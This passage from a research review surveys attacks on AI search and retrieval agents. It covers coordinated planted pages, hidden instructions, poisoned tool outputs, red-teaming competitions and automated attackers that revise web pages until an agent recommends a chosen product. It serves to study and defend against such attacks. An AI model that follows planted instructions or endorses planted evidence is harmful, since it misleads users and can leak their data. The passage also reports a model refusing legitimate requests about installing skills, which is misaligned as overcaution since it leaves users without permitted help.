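The researchers based the weights on their view of which claims influence readers most and have not calibrated them on actual readers, though they report that the overall pattern holds with other weights. The score could also count harmless matches, because planted documents contain true premises that an accurate report might repeat.

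With five planted documents, the PRISM score averaged 26.4%, ranging from 14.2% for comparisons of methods to 35.1% for questions about future trends. Pan and colleagues suggest that speculative subjects have fewer firm facts to contradict a false causal story. They describe these scores as an upper bound for the open web because the simulation ignored site reputation and spam filtering.

On a subset of ten questions, the coordinated documents scored 38.5%, compared with 23.0% for *PoisonedRAG*. Documents that each contained an argument but did not build on one another scored 27.9%. *EcoGEO* (2026) tested three search-agent models and also found that a set of pages designed to work together did better than pages optimised one by one. The agents could follow links to the supporting pages without finding them in the search results.

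### Whether the plan or the evidence did the damage

More planted documents could affect a report by changing the plan or by giving the agent more false evidence. To separate these effects, Pan and colleagues saved the subtask lists from runs with one and five planted documents, then reran each list with either one or five planted documents available to the searches.

| Source of the subtask list | PRISM with one document available | PRISM with five documents available |
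|---|---|---|
| Run with one planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Run with five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

With the first list, four extra documents made no difference, presumably because the agent seldom searched for anything they covered. Changing the list alone added 8.7 points, and changing the list and adding the documents added 15.4. The other 6.7 points therefore required both a poisoned plan and more documents to support it.

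This is good evidence that text planted early can do harm by determining what the agent searches for later. The exact split is less certain, because a gap of a few points may reflect variation between runs. The combination of a five-document plan and five available documents scored 29.5% here, while ordinary runs with five documents scored 26.4% on the same 25 questions.

Deeper research did not steadily increase the damage. With three planted documents, PRISM stayed between 13% and 16% at all four depths tested, but the form of the false material changed. Shallow reports tended to adopt the attacker's framing openly, while deeper ones stated more of the attacker's claims as fact. Extra rounds may therefore make an attack harder for readers to notice without making it more damaging.

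### Control over every search result

In Breadcrumbing, an attack by Li and colleagues that Luo and colleagues review, the attacker adds one entry to the results of every query, as a compromised search service could. This takes more access than publishing pages that an agent might find. Follow-up searches might otherwise dilute a single planted page, but here each one returns another entry that fits the same story. Coordinating the entries across searches makes the attack significantly more successful.

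Luo and colleagues conclude that studies should measure how many entries an attacker can insert per search round, not just the total. The per-round number matters because each extra search normally brings in more independent evidence, but also brings in more planted evidence if the attacker can add to every set of results.

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, assume an even more powerful attacker, who can alter anything the agent's tools return. They call the agent's difficulty the Truman Show problem, after the film about a man who unknowingly lives in a fabricated world.

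They tested two ways to exploit this. To test false content, they asked agents to judge claims using ten retrieved passages, some of them poisoned, and measured how many of the agents' definite verdicts were wrong. To test navigation loops, they added fake papers to a citation database built from 9,878 real ones. The fake papers cited one another in a circle, so an agent that kept following references would return to where it began. Each agent could make up to ten tool calls per task.

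The table shows results for five newer models. Half the passages were poisoned in the false-content test, and the loops were three papers long. The last column gives the share of the agent's paper lookups that were for fake papers.

| Model | Wrong verdicts | Entered a loop | Lookups spent on fake papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39% | 51% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 47% | 99% | 57% |
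| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 84% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52% | 71% | 53% |

An attacker can cause many wrong verdicts by poisoning less than half the evidence. On five older models, the average rate of wrong verdicts rose from 8% without an attack to 40% with one poisoned passage in ten and 56% with three. Poisoning five added only another 2 points.

Among the older models that Zhan and colleagues tested, runs that entered a trap averaged 3.8 retrieval calls, of which 2.0 went to fake papers. The agents returned to their first fake paper only 0.54 times on average, so the paper overstates its results when it describes them as collapsing into infinite loops. The length of the loop made almost no difference. Wasting about half the calls would still matter for an agent that can make only a few searches.

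A low loop rate can also be misleading. Llama-3-70B entered a loop in only 5.6% of runs, but it rarely used the tools enough to encounter one. It entered a loop in seven of the eight runs where it retrieved a paper and followed a reference. The same problem could affect tests of search agents, since an agent that rarely searches has few chances to read planted text.

Zhan and colleagues argue that resisting false content does not guarantee that a model will resist loops. Their newer results support this for some models, such as Qwen3.5, which had a middling rate of wrong verdicts but entered almost every loop. But the two models with the fewest wrong verdicts also entered loops least often. The loop test used a citation database, and web pages could trap an agent differently.

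The PIDP attack adds text to the query itself. This requires a stronger attacker, who can alter what the user or agent sends to the retriever as well as what the retriever returns. PIDP's success rates therefore don't show what an attacker who can only publish documents could achieve. Zhang and colleagues exclude this ability from their benchmark because they consider changing the user's query a different type of attack from poisoning.

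### Private information in search queries

Luo and colleagues describe MosaicLeaks, a benchmark by Gurung and colleagues that measures how much an agent's queries reveal about the private files it has read. Each of its 1,001 research tasks combines private company documents with public web pages. An observer model reads only the log of the agent's queries and tries to infer the private information the agent has read.

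The observer could infer what the agent was researching, claims from the documents, and the answers to private questions. Agents that performed better on the tasks tended to leak more because they put more context into their queries, so the problem is hard to fix by using a more capable agent.

Jeong and colleagues found that an observer may not need the wording of an agent's queries to infer hidden prompts and some characteristics of the user. The sequence of websites the agent visited, together with the size and timing of its network traffic, was enough, so encrypting the queries would not prevent the leak.

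An attacker does not need to plant text in either study. Rall and colleagues demonstrated a more active attack, in which hidden instructions on a malicious website made an agent retrieve sensitive company data and send it to the attacker's server. Luo and colleagues give no leak rates for these three studies. Their account shows that private information can leak while an agent searches, but not how often planted text would make an ordinary agent reveal more than it otherwise would.

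## Benchmarks for search agents and retrieval pipelines

The studies of repeated searching used different agents, documents and attacker goals, so their success rates are hard to compare. With a benchmark, researchers test many agents on the same cases and score them by the same rule.

A test case usually starts with a harmless request, such as asking which antivirus program protects best against ransomware. The tester plants a page among the search results with a specific goal, such as getting the agent to recommend a particular product regardless of its quality. A scoring rule determines whether the answer meets that goal. The tester also needs to measure the agent's usefulness, because an agent that refused every request would resist every attack. Running the same request without the planted page shows whether the agent would have recommended the product anyway.

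### How SafeSearch works

*SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 cases, 60 for each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful content, misinformation and prompt injection. In the prompt-injection cases, a planted page contains instructions to include certain information in the answer. SafeSearch by Zhan and co-authors is an unrelated method that uses reinforcement learning to make search agents both safe and useful.

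OpenAI's o4-mini generated a scenario for each case, selected the harm, and wrote guidelines for the fake page and a checklist for scoring the answer. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote the page, using the date of the test so that the page would look current.

The researchers tested 2,590 draft cases on a small model, Qwen3-8B, and kept only those in which the planted page caused the harm and ordinary search results did not. About 12% passed, ranging from 7% for prompt injection to 31% for advertising. The success rates therefore measure how often a page that has already misled Qwen3-8B also misleads another agent, not how often a typical bad page would.

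During a test, the search tool returned five real Google results followed by the planted page. The page appeared only in the first search, so the agent could look for better information afterwards. The researchers ran each case three times and averaged the results.

### Results by agent design and model

Dong and colleagues tested three designs. The simplest searches once for the user's exact words and gives the results to the model. In the tool-calling design, the model writes its own queries and can search up to three times. The deep-research design splits the question into parts, searches for each, and reviews the findings before deciding whether to continue, for up to three rounds. The researchers tested 17 models with the first two designs and five with the third, mostly in September 2025. The table shows overall attack success rates for eight of the models.

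| Model | One fixed search | Tool calling | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.5% | 77.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 70.8% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.1% | 65.8% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1% | 58.5% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8% | 64.8% | 30.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.8% | 4.6% | Not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.9% | 4.9% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5 | 18.4% | 5.0% | Not tested |

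GPT-4.1-mini's 90.5% was the highest overall rate in the main tests. The model mattered more than the design, since GPT-5 with a single fixed search did better than GPT-4.1-mini with deep research.

For the five models tested with all three designs, the average rate fell from 69% with one search to 57% with tool calling and 39% with deep research. The researchers attribute this to cross-checking between sources, but part of the drop for tool calling may occur because agents sometimes answer without searching and so never see the planted page.

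GPT-5-mini is an exception, with a rate more than three times higher with deep research than with tool calling. The deep-research design uses a copy of the one-search agent for each part of the question, which may have reintroduced the weakness of the simplest design, where GPT-5-mini's rate was 18.9%.

Across the same five models, moving from a single-search design to a deep research design cut the success rate of prompt injection from 68% to 11%, but that of misinformation only from 80% to 57%. This fits the results on repeated searching, in which agents ignored irrelevant commands more reliably than plausible false answers.

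A model also rated how helpful each answer seemed, without checking its accuracy. With tool calling, answers averaged 92.2 out of 100 when the planted page was present and 91.4 when it was absent. Users would therefore be unlikely to notice an attack from how helpful the answer seemed.

### When and where the page appears

The page's position made little difference. With GPT-4.1-mini and one fixed search, the attack succeeded 94.6% of the time when the page came first, 90.1% when it came at a random point in the middle, and 90.5% when it came last. Attacks succeeded more often when the tool returned fewer real results.

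SafeSearch tested timing by forcing agents to make exactly three searches and planting the page in the results of one. Planting it in the third search was more effective than planting it in the first. Salesforce found little difference between the first search and the fifth, but its agents could keep searching after they read the page, while SafeSearch's agents could not search again after the third search.

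Asking the page-writing model to be persuasive also raised the success rate noticeably, so stronger pages than the standard ones are possible. Using a different model to write the pages had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 67% to 71% for the tool-calling agent with GPT-4.1-mini. The success rate for the same agent was 78% in the main results, so repeating what looks like the same test can change the rate by about ten points.

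### SearchGEO and false evidence

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduced SearchGEO, a benchmark covering 13 newer models. It measures endorsement, meaning that the agent recommends the attacker's product or service. Its 44 questions concern health, finance, law and consumer technology. The researchers ran each question once with clean search results and once with each of six kinds of planted material, for 308 cases per model.

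The planted pages replaced either the top result or the top three of ten results. They always appeared in the agent's first search and could appear again if a later query was similar. Other follow-up searches returned clean results. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Planted material | Average of 13 models | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
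| Hidden instruction | 0.3% | 0% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false claim | 2.4% | 0% | 0% | 18.2% |
| Claim only in the search-result summary | 1.2% | 0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| One page with faked authority | 14.2% | 0% | 22.7% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem independent | 24.8% | 2.3% | 34.1% | 72.7% |
| Three pages that cite one another | 37.2% | 2.3% | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| All attacks | 13.4% | 0.8% | 20.1% | 31.4% |

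No attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest overall attack success rate, followed by the other two Gemini models. The overall rates depend heavily on the mix of attacks, since half of the attack types almost never worked.

The researchers hid instructions and claims in the same parts of the same pages and changed only the wording, so the two can be compared directly. Gemini 3 Flash followed the instruction in 2.3% of cases but accepted the claim in 18.2%. A benchmark that contained only instructions would have made this model look much safer than it was.

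Chen and colleagues also varied the number of planted pages, using Gemini 3 Flash. With seemingly independent pages, the success rate rose from 39% for one page to 55% for two and 77% for three. Repeating a single page made almost no difference, which suggests that the model responded to apparent agreement between sources rather than to the amount of planted text. The researchers found no significant effect of rank, but with roughly 44 cases per position, they could have missed a moderate one.

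Some failed attacks still changed the answer. A judge scored how far each answer had moved towards the attacker's claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among the runs where the planted pages cited one another and the agent didn't recommend the product, 15% of answers had moved by at least 0.3 compared with the clean run. These answers count as unaffected under a yes-or-no success rate.

### When a low score does not carry over

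GPT-5.4-mini's rate was much higher than 0.8% on a different task. Chen and colleagues asked agents to recommend a skill, an add-on that gives an AI assistant a new ability, and planted three pages about a skill that did not exist. GPT-5.4-mini accepted the fake skill in 17 of 18 cases, the larger GPT-5.5 in 16, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

In ten further cases about OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, Claude was so cautious that it gave no useful answer even when the search results were clean. In eight of them, it rejected OpenClaw itself or the idea of installing a skill for it. SearchGEO's main success rate would not show this problem, because refusing a legitimate request counts as resisting the attack.

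The software around the model can also affect an attack's success rate. When the researchers ran three models inside OpenClaw's default set-up, the success rate of the page with faked authority fell by 11 points against DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9 points against MiniMax-M2.7, but rose by 32 points against Gemini 3 Flash. One agent's score may therefore be a poor predictor of the score of another agent built on the same model.

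### OpenRAG-Soc and real retrieval

In SafeSearch and SearchGEO, the tester guarantees that the planted page appears in the search results. In OpenRAG-Soc, the benchmark from *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026), a retriever has to find the planted page in a collection of 6,200 pages in the style of social media. The system searches once, with either a keyword or an embedding retriever, and by default the model reads the top five passages. The model's prompt already tells it not to follow instructions in the retrieved text.

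The attacker hides instructions in parts of a page that a human reader would not normally see, such as image descriptions, invisible characters or off-screen text. The four models tested were open-weight and dated from 2024 or earlier. Without further defences, they followed the hidden instructions for 24.9% of questions on average. The rate ranged from 9.6% for labels intended for screen readers to 34.0% for hidden sections of text.

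Guo and Wei measure changes in the ranking of planted pages separately from changes in the answer, so if an attack fails, a tester can see whether the retriever or the model stopped it. Their design has no grader, rewriter or second search.

### Scoring what happens before the answer

SafeSearch's main score covers only the final answer, but Dong and colleagues also looked for signs of caution in 842 summaries of GPT-5-mini's reasoning. They report that the attack succeeded in 151 of the 178 runs where the model didn't reflect on the search results. This can't be right, because it implies 274 successful attacks in total, while their two other breakdowns of the same runs each show 150. The success and failure counts for these 178 runs were probably swapped. If so, the attack succeeded in 15% of runs without reflection and 19% of runs with it, which gives no sign that reflection helped. Discussing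 the credibility of sources looks more promising, as the attack succeeded in 15% of runs where the model discussed it and 35% of runs where it didn't.

In September 2026, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, went further with HAE-GEO, a benchmark that follows an agent from its first contact with a planted page to its answer. The agents had to find products in a collection of 72,039 real web pages and 770 planted ones, which promoted made-up brands. A search returned only titles, addresses and dates, and the agent then chose which pages to open. It could take up to ten rounds. The researchers recorded five events:

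- Exposure, when a planted page that names the fake brand appears in what the agent sees.
- Adoption, when the agent treats the brand as a candidate before giving its final answer.
- Verification, when the agent searches for independent evidence about the brand and opens a new page that the attacker did not write.
- Endorsement, when the final answer presents the brand positively, even if only as worth considering.
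- Recovery, when the agent adopts the brand, then verifies it and leaves it out of its recommendations.

The main score is the share of exposed agents that go on to endorse the brand:

$$\text{fooled rate} = \frac{\text{runs with exposure and endorsement}}{\text{runs with exposure}}$$

The benchmark's attack success rate counts only runs in which the agent saw the attack, so it resembles the result of a forced-insertion test. The benchmark also records how often the agent saw the attack, so a tester can multiply the two rates to get the end-to-end success rate.

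The planted pages come in three versions, which make the same false claim with increasing apparent support. The simplest only asserts it, the next places it in a natural-looking guide or review, and the most elaborate adds ratings, certificates and user feedback. Bi and colleagues tested ten models, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen family. As the support grew, the agents became worse at recognising the evidence as suspicious. Agents that searched and opened pages themselves were substantially less likely to endorse the brand than agents given all the retrieved text at once, but they were not consistently better at recognising bad evidence. Prompts that urged caution made the agents verify more, but this rarely led them to recover from the false evidence.

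Checking a claim and correcting it are therefore separate skills, and a score based only on the final answer can't distinguish them. The recovery measure counts adoption only when the agent states it in a visible message, so it could miss a brand that a model adopts and then drops in hidden reasoning.

### Benchmarks for agents that use tools

Researchers often test prompt injection with three older benchmarks. InjecAgent (2024) tests whether an agent obeys instructions in a tool's output. AgentDojo (2024) does this with simulated tools, and measures both whether the agent completes the user's task and whether it performs the action the attacker wants. WASP (2025) tests agents that operate websites in a sandbox. It distinguishes intermediate success, when the agent starts to follow the attacker's instructions, from end-to-end success, when the agent completes the attacker's goal.

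Luo and colleagues note that these benchmarks can include injections in retrieved content, but that their tasks centre on tool use rather than research. None of the three tests retrieval, grading or query rewriting separately. An agent that never takes an unauthorised action could do well on all three and still recommend a fake product because several web pages praised it.

### How the benchmarks compare

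| Benchmark | How planted text reaches the model | Search rounds | Intermediate steps scored | Attack | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSearch, Dong and colleagues | Forced into the first search, among real results | One or several | No, apart from one side analysis | Fixed | 17, in late 2025 |
| SearchGEO, Chen and colleagues | Forced into the first search and similar later ones | Several | No | Fixed | 13, in the first half of 2026 |
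| OpenRAG-Soc, Guo and Wei | Real retrieval | One | Retrieval | Fixed, with an adaptive set | Four open-weight models from 2024 or earlier |
| HAE-GEO, Bi and colleagues | Real retrieval | Up to ten | Exposure, adoption, verification and recovery | Fixed, at three levels | Ten, in 2026 |
| InjecAgent | Forced into a tool's output | No search task | No | Fixed | Models available in 2024 |
| AgentDojo | Forced into the output of simulated tools | Several tool calls | No | Fixed, though testers can add others | Models available in 2024 |
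| WASP | Placed on sandboxed websites | Several browsing steps | Whether the agent starts to comply | Fixed | Models available in 2025 |

HAE-GEO comes closest to testing agentic RAG as a whole, because the agent has to find the planted page and can search again after reading it. But it has no separate yes-or-no grader, and it records later queries to see whether the agent checks a claim, not whether the attacker chose the query. Its planted pages also contain only false evidence, not instructions. *Can It Reach the Generator?* tracks planted text through retrieval, reranking and generation, but only for a single search. A benchmark that scored grading and query rewriting separately would have to log each verdict and each new query, then compare them with a run without planted text.

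SearchGEO and HAE-GEO test newer models than the other benchmarks, but even these are no longer the most capable. Results in SearchGEO range from 0% to 31%, which suggests that newer models aren't automatically safe, so each model's resistance needs to be tested.

### Using a model as the judge

All four search and retrieval benchmarks rely on automated scoring, since people can't read thousands of answers. Two SafeSearch authors took about eight and five hours to label 200 answers. GPT-4.1-mini, guided by the checklist, agreed with them on 96% and 98% of these answers. But a judge that called every answer unsafe would have agreed with them on roughly 87%, because the answers came from three agents that the attacks misled 85% to 91% of the time.

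Two other checks give better evidence of the judge's reliability. When five models judged the same 500 answers, nearly half of them unsafe, the resulting attack success rates ranged only from 45.0% to 47.4%. In runs without a planted page, the judge flagged the target harm in just 0.8% of answers on average, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of 4.6% is unlikely to be mostly judging error. A checklist helps because the judge looks for specific statements instead of deciding what counts as unsafe.

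Judging errors matter most when attacks rarely succeed. Guo and Wei used pattern matching and a small classifier to detect whether a model had followed an instruction. When they compared this detector with human labels, they found that it had wrongly flagged 43 of 840 answers, or about 5%. If the same error rate applied across the benchmark, a model that never followed the instructions would still appear to follow them about 5% of the time. Undefended models would still be considered vulnerable, but these errors could account for all of a reported rate near 5%.

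In SearchGEO, GPT-5.4-mini wrote the original fake pages and judged the answers, and it was also one of the models tested. This could have biased the results in its favour, but two checks showed little sign of bias. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with all of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts on a sample of answers, and when Claude rewrote a sample of the fake pages, the outcome changed in at most one of GPT-5.4-mini's cases.

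Letting each agent judge its own answers would be a worse choice. Chen and colleagues asked the models to rate the credibility of their own answers to the consumer-technology questions, without telling them about the attack. When the attack had succeeded, the models rated their answers 0.61 out of 1 on average, while GPT-5.4-mini, judging separately, rated the same answers 0.30.

Bi and colleagues split the scoring between two copies of GPT-5.5. They tell one copy which brands are fake, and it scores how well the agent resisted them. The other scores the quality of the evidence and the usefulness of the answer without that information, so knowledge of the attack can't influence those scores.

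### How forced insertion can overstate the risk

SearchGEO's results for Gemini 3 Flash show how much the guarantee of placement can matter. Three seemingly independent pages succeeded 77% of the time when all of them appeared in the results. Suppose that on the real web, an attacker who published three such pages got all of them into the results for 5% of relevant searches, two for 10%, one for 15% and none for the other 70%. Using the measured rates for three, two and one page, the overall success rate would be

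$$0.05 \times 0.77 + 0.10 \times 0.55 + 0.15 \times 0.39 \approx 0.15$$

The forced test would overstate the end-to-end rate about fivefold. The placement figures are invented, and an attacker who targeted an obscure question might do much better. An attacker can also improve the odds by editing a page that agents already find. In WARP, an attack that Luo and colleagues review, three open-source research agents retrieved the altered text in 57% to 76% of runs and cited it in 38% to 51% of reports after about 13 words were changed on one such page.

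### How a fixed attack can understate it

Testing with a fixed set of planted texts measures only how well those texts work. Guo and Wei tested their original instructions and an adaptive set on 2,350 real blog posts, documentation pages and forum pages. Without added defences, the attack success rate rose from 22.7% with the original instructions to 28.9% with the adaptive set. For every 1,000 questions, the fixed test would therefore miss at least 62 on which the adaptive attacker could succeed. This figure may still be too low, because the attacker did not tailor the text to the system's exact prompt.

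Choosing cases that have already misled a similar model can make a larger difference. Dong and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini at its medium reasoning setting on 135 advertising cases, including 27 that had misled it at its lowest setting and 108 that had misled only Qwen3-8B. The attack succeeded in 30.9% of runs in the first group, 6.2% in the second, and about 11% overall. An attacker who tested pages at the lowest setting and used only those that worked would succeed nearly three times as often as the overall rate suggests.

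## Red-teaming by people and by automated attackers

A fixed benchmark tests an agent against text written in advance, whereas a red-teamer, who may be a person or another language model, can change an attack after seeing it fail. Selecting the SafeSearch pages that had already worked made a large difference, and a red-teamer can also rewrite the pages that fail.

### The attack loop and the number of attempts

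Most red-teaming follows the same loop:

1. The attacker writes a passage meant to achieve a particular goal, such as getting an agent to recommend a certain hotel.
2. The agent handles a user's request with the passage in place.
3. A person, a program or another model scores the result.
4. The attacker revises the passage and tries again, until it works or the attempts run out.

The number of attempts has a large effect on the reported rate. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

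$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{100} \approx 0.87$$

Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose the 2% average comes from an attack that always works in 2% of scenarios and never works in the rest. Trying it 100 times in each scenario would still succeed in only 2% of them. But an attacker who learns from failures can improve with each attempt. Because the formula can't reliably predict the success rate, a tester has to measure it at each number of attempts.

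### A public competition against 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI, with a $40,000 prize pool. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

The competition had 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that call tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one, an assistant checks a user's inbox for urgent messages, and the attacker plants a marketing email to make it mark a message about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, the attacker had to cause the harmful action and keep the agent's final reply from revealing it.

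Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on tool-calling agents succeeded most often, at 4.8%, followed by attacks on computer-use agents at 3.1% and coding agents at 2.5%.

These rates look low partly because they include every exploratory attempt. Participants could try a text, read the agent's response, and ask for a verdict only if the response looked promising. They submitted 67,634 attempts for judging, and 12.8% of those succeeded, compared with 3.2% of all attempts. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

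The results for Opus 4.5 also show why the independence formula can mislead. The model faced about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 324 per scenario. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, participants would have beaten it in about 80% of scenarios instead of 35%. Some scenarios were probably much harder than others, although participants also didn't divide their attempts evenly.

To test transfer between models, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had originally succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. Attackers may therefore benefit from developing attacks against a resistant model, though only 44 of the rerun attacks had originally succeeded against Opus 4.5. One group of 63 nearly identical texts, which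 presented the conversation as a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

The competition can't show how often planted text would reach a retrieval agent, because the organisers inserted each attack directly into the agent's context, as in any frozen-context test. Participants could also see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. The models date from 2025, and most ran with extended reasoning switched off. Some of the paper's authors work at companies whose models were tested, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, but participants saw only anonymised model names.

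### When the attacker's email has to be retrieved

*LLMail-Inject*, an earlier competition, did include retrieval. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) built a simulated email assistant and invited the public to attack it. Participants wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a message to an address the organisers had specified. Over two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions.

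The first phase had four levels. In the first two, the assistant summarised recent emails, which always included the attacker's. In the other two, it answered a question about a named project or a budget, using the ten most relevant emails picked by a retriever. The attack could work only if the attacker's email was among those ten. The email then had to get past the defence in place and make the assistant produce a message with the right address and content. The table shows how the first phase's submissions fared at each of these stages.

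| Stage | Submissions remaining | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 371,000 | – |
| Email reached the assistant | 362,000 | 98% |
| Defence did not detect it | 180,000 | 50% |
| Assistant tried to send a message | 7,200 | 4% |
| Address was correct | 6,100 | 85% |
| Content was also correct | 3,000 | 49% |

Retrieval stopped only about 2% of submissions, but this figure includes the two levels where retrieval couldn't fail. All of the roughly 9,000 failures must have come from the other two levels. If those levels received, for example, half of the submissions, their failure rate would have been about 5%.

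That is still low compared with the shopping-assistant experiment, in which the retriever missed 41% of listings with a fixed override instruction. Participants in LLMail-Inject knew the topic of the user's question and learned after each submission whether the assistant had retrieved their email, so retrieval failures were easy to fix. Some used the subject line to make the email more relevant.

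Retrieval didn't consistently make the later stages harder either. Teams that eventually beat a text classifier made an average of 49 failed submissions before their first success at the second level, which had no retrieval, and 46 and 55 at the two retrieval levels. Against a language model acting as a judge, the average was 225 at the second level and 518 and 535 at the retrieval levels, but it was 677 at the first level, which also had no retrieval. Results varied very widely between teams, and the levels also differed in the user's request, so retrieval may not explain these differences.

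The stages also affected one another. The assistant tried to send a message in response to about 19% of the emails that a defence detected, but only 4% of those that went undetected. Text forceful enough to control a model is apparently easier to detect. Multiplying the overall detection and compliance rates as if they were independent would therefore overestimate the number of undetected attempts by a factor of almost three.

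Fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded, but many teams had at least one that did. On the hardest retrieval level with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of teams that tried to beat the text classifier did so, and 17% beat all the defences combined. No team beat the combined defences on that model in the second phase, but that phase used only the two levels without retrieval, and the organisers had strengthened several defences at once.

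Abdelnabi and colleagues also replayed the collected attacks on models that were not in the competition. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 23% on GPT-5. The researchers then had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on techniques from the competition, with no chance to revise them. These succeeded 18% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2.

### An automated attacker that keeps notes

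A program can also revise failed attacks. Simple versions use a language model to do this, but they start from scratch on each new case. In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) designed PIMiner to apply lessons from earlier cases to new ones.

PIMiner keeps a library of strategy files, which starts with only a blank template. Each file describes a type of attack, the models and tasks it suits, examples, and the conditions under which it fails. For a new case, one model selects up to three files. An attacker model then writes a passage, reads the agent's response and revises the passage, for up to ten attempts. The attacker also receives a summary of what worked on earlier cases in the same dataset. After a full set of cases, another model updates the library with the new successes and failures.

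The researchers built the library on 20 scenarios from the Gray Swan competition and 20 cases from AgentDojo, using four target models. They then tested it on the remaining 21 competition scenarios and 30 other AgentDojo cases. The table shows how often PIMiner succeeded within ten attempts.

| Target model | Competition scenarios | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1 | 62% | 53% |
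| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5% | 3% |

Of the four models tested, only Sonnet 4.5 was among those used to build PIMiner's library. The figures are rough because there were so few cases. The 5% and 3% for Opus 4.5 each represent a single success.

A good part of PIMiner's success rate comes from its notes. The library and the summary of earlier cases together raised the rate by an average of about 18 to 20 percentage points across four models that PIMiner hadn't practised on. The library also helped other attackers. It raised the success rate of a simpler program that used Gemini 2.5 Flash from 14% to 52% against GPT-4o-mini.

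Wang and colleagues report that PIMiner succeeded on 29% of its first attempts against Sonnet 4.5, compared with 1% for human participants. The comparison favours PIMiner, because the human figure includes every exploratory attempt, while PIMiner had already practised on this model. But the result undermines Dziemian and colleagues' description of their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn.

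PIMiner has access to the user's task and receives feedback from the tester on whether each attack worked. It also doesn't have to get its text retrieved, but someone attacking a retrieval agent would, and they might never learn whether their attack worked.

### Revising a web page until it ranks first

SIREN (Caville, Kayser and colleagues, 2026, *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*) is closer to agentic RAG. It tries to get a real business to the top of a recommendation by editing one web page that the assistant has already found.

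The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 four questions requesting ranked lists of restaurants, hotels and wildlife tours in named cities, and saved the pages each model found. In each trial, an attacker model tried to promote one business by editing a saved copy of one page with one of 23 techniques. The target model then answered from the same pages in the same order, and a judge reported the business's rank. The attacker had 20 attempts, each starting from a clean copy of the page. The table shows the share of trials in which the business had reached first place by a given attempt.

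| Trials | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 124 trials | 10% | 32% | 41% | 50% |
| Haiku 4.5, all techniques on two questions | 13% | 39% | 48% | 61% |
| Sonnet 5, all techniques on two questions | 0% | 4% | 17% | 26% |

A test that stopped after one attempt would have found no successful attacks on Sonnet 5 in these 46 trials. The independence formula would again have been wrong, but by overestimating the success rate. With a 10% chance on every attempt, it predicts success within 20 attempts in about 87% of all trials, but only half succeeded.

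In one trial against Sonnet 5, the attacker began with general praise for a tour operator, which earned the business only an honourable mention. The attacker then added specific review figures like those the model had cited for rival operators, and the business rose to second. Repeating these figures across many links sent it back out of the ranking. On the ninth attempt, the attacker used them more sparingly and the business came first. The model had earlier attributed the invented statistic to the business, but now stated it as fact.

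Claims like these generally worked better than commands. When the attacker added claims or ready-made rankings to the visible text of a page, the business reached first place in 10 of 12 trials. Instructions to the model in the visible text succeeded in 2 of 12. In SearchGEO, too, agents resisted planted instructions better than false evidence.

To check that the successes weren't luck, the researchers ran the unedited pages 160 times, and the business never came first. They also replayed each of the 62 successful edits in ten new sessions. The business kept first place in 94% of the replays with Haiku 4.5 but only 58% with Sonnet 5, so a single success can overstate how reliable an attack is.

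The 50% figure pools two rounds of testing. In the second round, Caville and colleagues used only eight techniques that had done well in the first, so the figure isn't the average for all 23. The experiment also doesn't show how much the feedback helped, because an attacker might have succeeded by trying 20 different edits without seeing the results. The researchers held the search results fixed, but on the live web, the edit might change the page's position or the search tool might remove it.

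### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

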